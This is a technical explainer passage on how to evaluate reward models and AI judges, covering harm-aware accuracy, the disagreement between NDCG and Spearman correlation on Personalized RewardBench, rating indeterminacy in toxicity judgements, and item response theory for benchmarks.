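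A reward model's mistake can even help training. Suppose the best answer deserves a score of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and all others −1. The language model initially writes the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30% of the time, so its average score is −0.44. In the simplest version of the theory, training pushes an answer up in proportion to its probability times how far its score exceeds the average. The push is 0.01 × 1.44 for the best answer and 0.3 × 1.24 for the mediocre one, about 26 times as large. The language model soon writes the mediocre answer nearly every time, which raises its average score to almost 0.8. Progress then almost stops, because the best answer is even rarer than before and scores only 0.2 above the average. If the reward model had wrongly given the mediocre answer −1, training would have moved straight towards the best one.

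Shang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a small Qwen model to follow two instructions at once. If the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. In that case, rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both. When the two instructions were about equally easy at the start, both scoring rules tended to work.

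They derive harm-aware accuracy from this theory. Like ordinary accuracy, it compares the reward model's score for the preferred answer to each prompt with its scores for the rejected answers. But it doesn't count a mistake if every rejected answer scores below the average for the language model's own answers. Suppose that average is 0.5. If the preferred answer scores 0.2 and the rejected one 0.3, ordinary accuracy counts a mistake and harm-aware accuracy doesn't. If the answers score 0.6 and 0.7, both measures count a mistake. Harm-aware accuracy requires sampling some answers from the language model, which takes little compute compared with training it.

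To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, again with ArmoRM in place of human preferences. Harm-aware accuracy typically predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually led to more improvement than choosing by ordinary accuracy. But the Spearman correlations were all below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation has to be about 0.56 to be statistically significant, so none of these is good evidence of a relationship on its own. The theory suggests giving less weight to answers that the language model seldom writes, but doing so didn't consistently help.

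These correlations are far below the 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found for best-of-N selection, though the two studies differ in their prompts, their models and how they use the scores. For now, a developer who wants to know which of several decent reward models will work best in reinforcement learning probably has to run some of the training.

### Six reward models and two verdicts

The measure of agreement can also determine whether a benchmark seems to predict results. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Each of its 2,830 questions comes from a different user and has a list of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covers these points and one that avoids them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for accuracy and relevance, though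 the answers that avoid the points scored somewhat lower. The best reward model or judge chose the answer that covers the points about 75% of the time.

Ma and colleagues then used six reward models for best-of-16 selection, and had an AI judge check how well the selected answers covered each user's points. They report an NDCG of 0.92 and a Spearman correlation of 0.26 between the benchmark's ranking of the six models and their ranking by these results. The NDCG suggests that the benchmark predicts the results almost perfectly, while the Spearman correlation suggests that it hardly predicts them at all.

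| Reward model | Place on the benchmark | Place in best-of-16 selection |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 2 | 5 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 4 | 4 |
| InternLM2 20B | 5 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 6 | 2 |

The benchmark put the right model, InternLM2 7B, first, and NDCG rewards this heavily. In the version that Ma and colleagues use, the best of the six models has a gain of 63, the second 31 and the last 1. Any ranking with the right model first therefore scores at least 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order. If we kept InternLM2 7B first and shuffled the other five at random, the average NDCG would be 0.94, slightly higher than the benchmark's 0.92. The benchmark's order for those five has a Spearman correlation of −0.3 with their results in use. The model that came last on the benchmark, at 54% accuracy, was second best in use.

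Ranking six models at random gives an average NDCG of about 0.70. The two older benchmarks in Ma and colleagues' comparison scored 0.66 and 0.70, no better than chance. Their own benchmark scored higher, at 0.92, but a random order would put the right model first one time in six.

A developer who only wants to find the best reward model may reasonably prefer NDCG, and here the benchmark would have led to the right choice. Someone who wants to know whether a higher benchmark score generally means better results needs the Spearman correlation, but with only six models it would have to be at least about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Ma and colleagues argue that their rankings are robust because they estimated each model's accuracy from hundreds of questions. That makes each accuracy fairly precise, but the correlation is still calculated from only six models.

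The agreement was slightly higher for reinforcement learning, with an NDCG of 0.93 and a Spearman correlation of 0.37. This is consistent with the finding that best-of-N results are easier to predict, because ranking the models by reinforcement learning results instead of best-of-N results only swaps the models in fourth and fifth place.

### When several ratings are reasonable

AI judges need a different check. Developers typically collect several human ratings of each item, treat the majority rating as correct, and select the judge that agrees with it most often. This assumes that each item has one correct rating. But reasonable people may disagree about whether a comment is toxic, and one person may find both "toxic" and "not toxic" defensible.

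Suppose ten people rate a comment. Four consider only "toxic" reasonable, and six would accept either rating but choose "not toxic" when they have to pick one. The majority rating is "not toxic", so a judge that answers "toxic" is marked wrong. But if we ask people to mark every rating they find reasonable, all ten accept "toxic" and only six accept "not toxic", so the same judge has given the more widely accepted answer.

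Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an early version of the paper they later published as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They call the first kind of question forced choice and the second a response set. Even if people never make careless errors, the forced choices don't reveal the response sets, because someone who accepts both ratings and picks one gives the same answer as someone who accepts only that one. The form can distinguish these people only if it has an option for every combination of acceptable ratings, including one, such as "maybe", that raters must choose when both ratings seem reasonable.

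The lost information matters most when people and judges resolve uncertainty in opposite directions. If people tend to choose "not toxic" when unsure and a judge tends to choose "toxic", they will often disagree about comments that both would rate as ambiguous. Another judge may match the forced choices better but interpret the comments less accurately. In simulations with this kind of mismatch, majority agreement was an unreliable way to select a judge. Comparing the full distribution of people's choices with the judge's worked better.

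Guerdan and colleagues also tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity in online comments. The existing human ratings were forced choices, so the researchers had to assume what share of the raters who didn't choose "toxic" would also have accepted that label. They tried values from zero to 40%. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half the raters would accept the label, then measured how often each judge made the same decision.

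| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, same decision | 61% | 66% | 68% | 55% | 42% |
| Mistral Small, same decision | 6% | 26% | 52% | 84% | 100% |

Claude always scores higher on agreement with the majority, because that score uses only the forced choices, which never change. But Claude makes better decisions than Mistral only in the first three columns. In the last column, Claude is right less than half the time, while Mistral is always right.

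The assumption matters so much because it changes how many raters must choose "toxic" for a comment to count as toxic. If nobody has hidden doubts, half must choose it. If 40% of the others would also accept that rating, one rater in six is enough, since 1/6 + 0.4 × 5/6 = 1/2, and many more comments count as toxic. Mistral's figures are what we would expect from a judge that flags almost every comment, so its perfect score in the last column may not reflect good judgement.

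Nobody knows which column is closest to the truth, because nobody asked the raters for response sets. More elaborate measures of agreement don't remove the need to collect them. Two of these measures selected Mistral even in the first column, where it made the same decision as people only 6% of the time. It is safer to compare the decisions the judge will make, such as which comments to remove, with the decisions people's response sets would lead to.

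Collecting better ratings needn't cost more. In the simulations, one rating per item on a form that covered every combination was as useful for selecting a judge as three ratings per item on a form that forced a choice. But one rating is still unreliable for deciding a single item, because it led to a different decision from the whole population's on about 30% of items.

### Choosing between two correct answers

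When questions have right answers, developers can rank language models by accuracy or by having a judge compare their answers in pairs. The 2026 paper *Correct Looks Better* found that the two methods produce similar rankings, with correlations above 0.9 on five benchmarks.

An imperfect judge can still prefer the more accurate model's answers on a majority of questions. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly and another 40%, and their mistakes are independent. Only the first is right on 48% of questions, and only the second on 8%. If a judge picks the correct answer in 90% of these cases, they give the first model wins on 44% of all questions. To reach a majority, it must also win more than about 14% of the remaining questions, on which both models are right or both are wrong.

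The outcome is much less certain when the models have similar accuracy. If the second model's accuracy is 70%, only one of the two is right on 38% of questions, and the first model wins 23 of those 38 percentage points. On the other 62%, both are right or, less often, both are wrong, so the judge has to decide on something other than correctness, perhaps length, layout or clarity of explanation. If it prefers the second model's style on 60% of these questions, the second model wins 52% of all comparisons despite being less accurate.

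A judge can therefore achieve a high correlation over a wide range of models and still put neighbouring models in the wrong order. As models improve, both answers in a comparison are more often correct, and the ranking depends more on the judge's taste. That may be what a developer wants, since users also care about clarity, but the result no longer measures accuracy. Reporting the win rate separately for questions that both models answered correctly would show how much of the ranking comes from style. Judges could also be allowed to call a tie, for the same reason that people need a "maybe" option.

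### Remedies from educational testing

Multiple-choice benchmarks need no judge because each question has a fixed set of options and an answer key. Examiners have long used this format and know its weaknesses. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur et al., 2025) recommends borrowing several of their remedies. Where possible, it recommends having models write or explain an answer instead of picking one, which is closer to how people use them. Where multiple choice makes sense, it recommends guidelines for writing questions, scoring rules that discourage guessing, and item response theory for finding harder questions.

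Guidelines help with questions that have no correct option, or more than one, and with options that give the answer away. If the correct option is usually the longest, a model can score well without reading the question. Researchers can check for this by showing a model the options without the question and seeing whether it beats chance.

The usual rule against guessing subtracts 1/(*n* − 1) of a point for each wrong answer to a question with *n* options. With four options, a guesser gains a point a quarter of the time and loses a third of a point the rest of the time, for an average of zero. If models answer every question, this is the same as the correction for chance given earlier, so it can't change their order. The rule becomes useful when models may leave questions blank, because the score then also reflects whether a model can identify the questions it is likely to get wrong. This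 matters more with a stricter penalty. If a wrong answer loses a full point, answering raises a model's expected score only when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. The instructions have to state the penalty so that the model can adapt to it.

In a common version of item response theory, which psychologists also use to score forced-choice questionnaires, a model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

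P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

Here *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The information the question gives about a model's ability is *a*² × P × (1 − P), which is highest when the model has a 50% chance of success. If two questions discriminate equally well, one that a model gets right 98% of the time gives less than a twelfth as much information as one it gets right half the time. A benchmark on which all the leading models score 98% may therefore need thousands of questions to separate them, while a few hundred harder questions could separate them better.

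The same analysis can find faulty questions. If strong models get a question wrong more often than weak ones, its estimated discrimination is negative, and someone should check the answer key.
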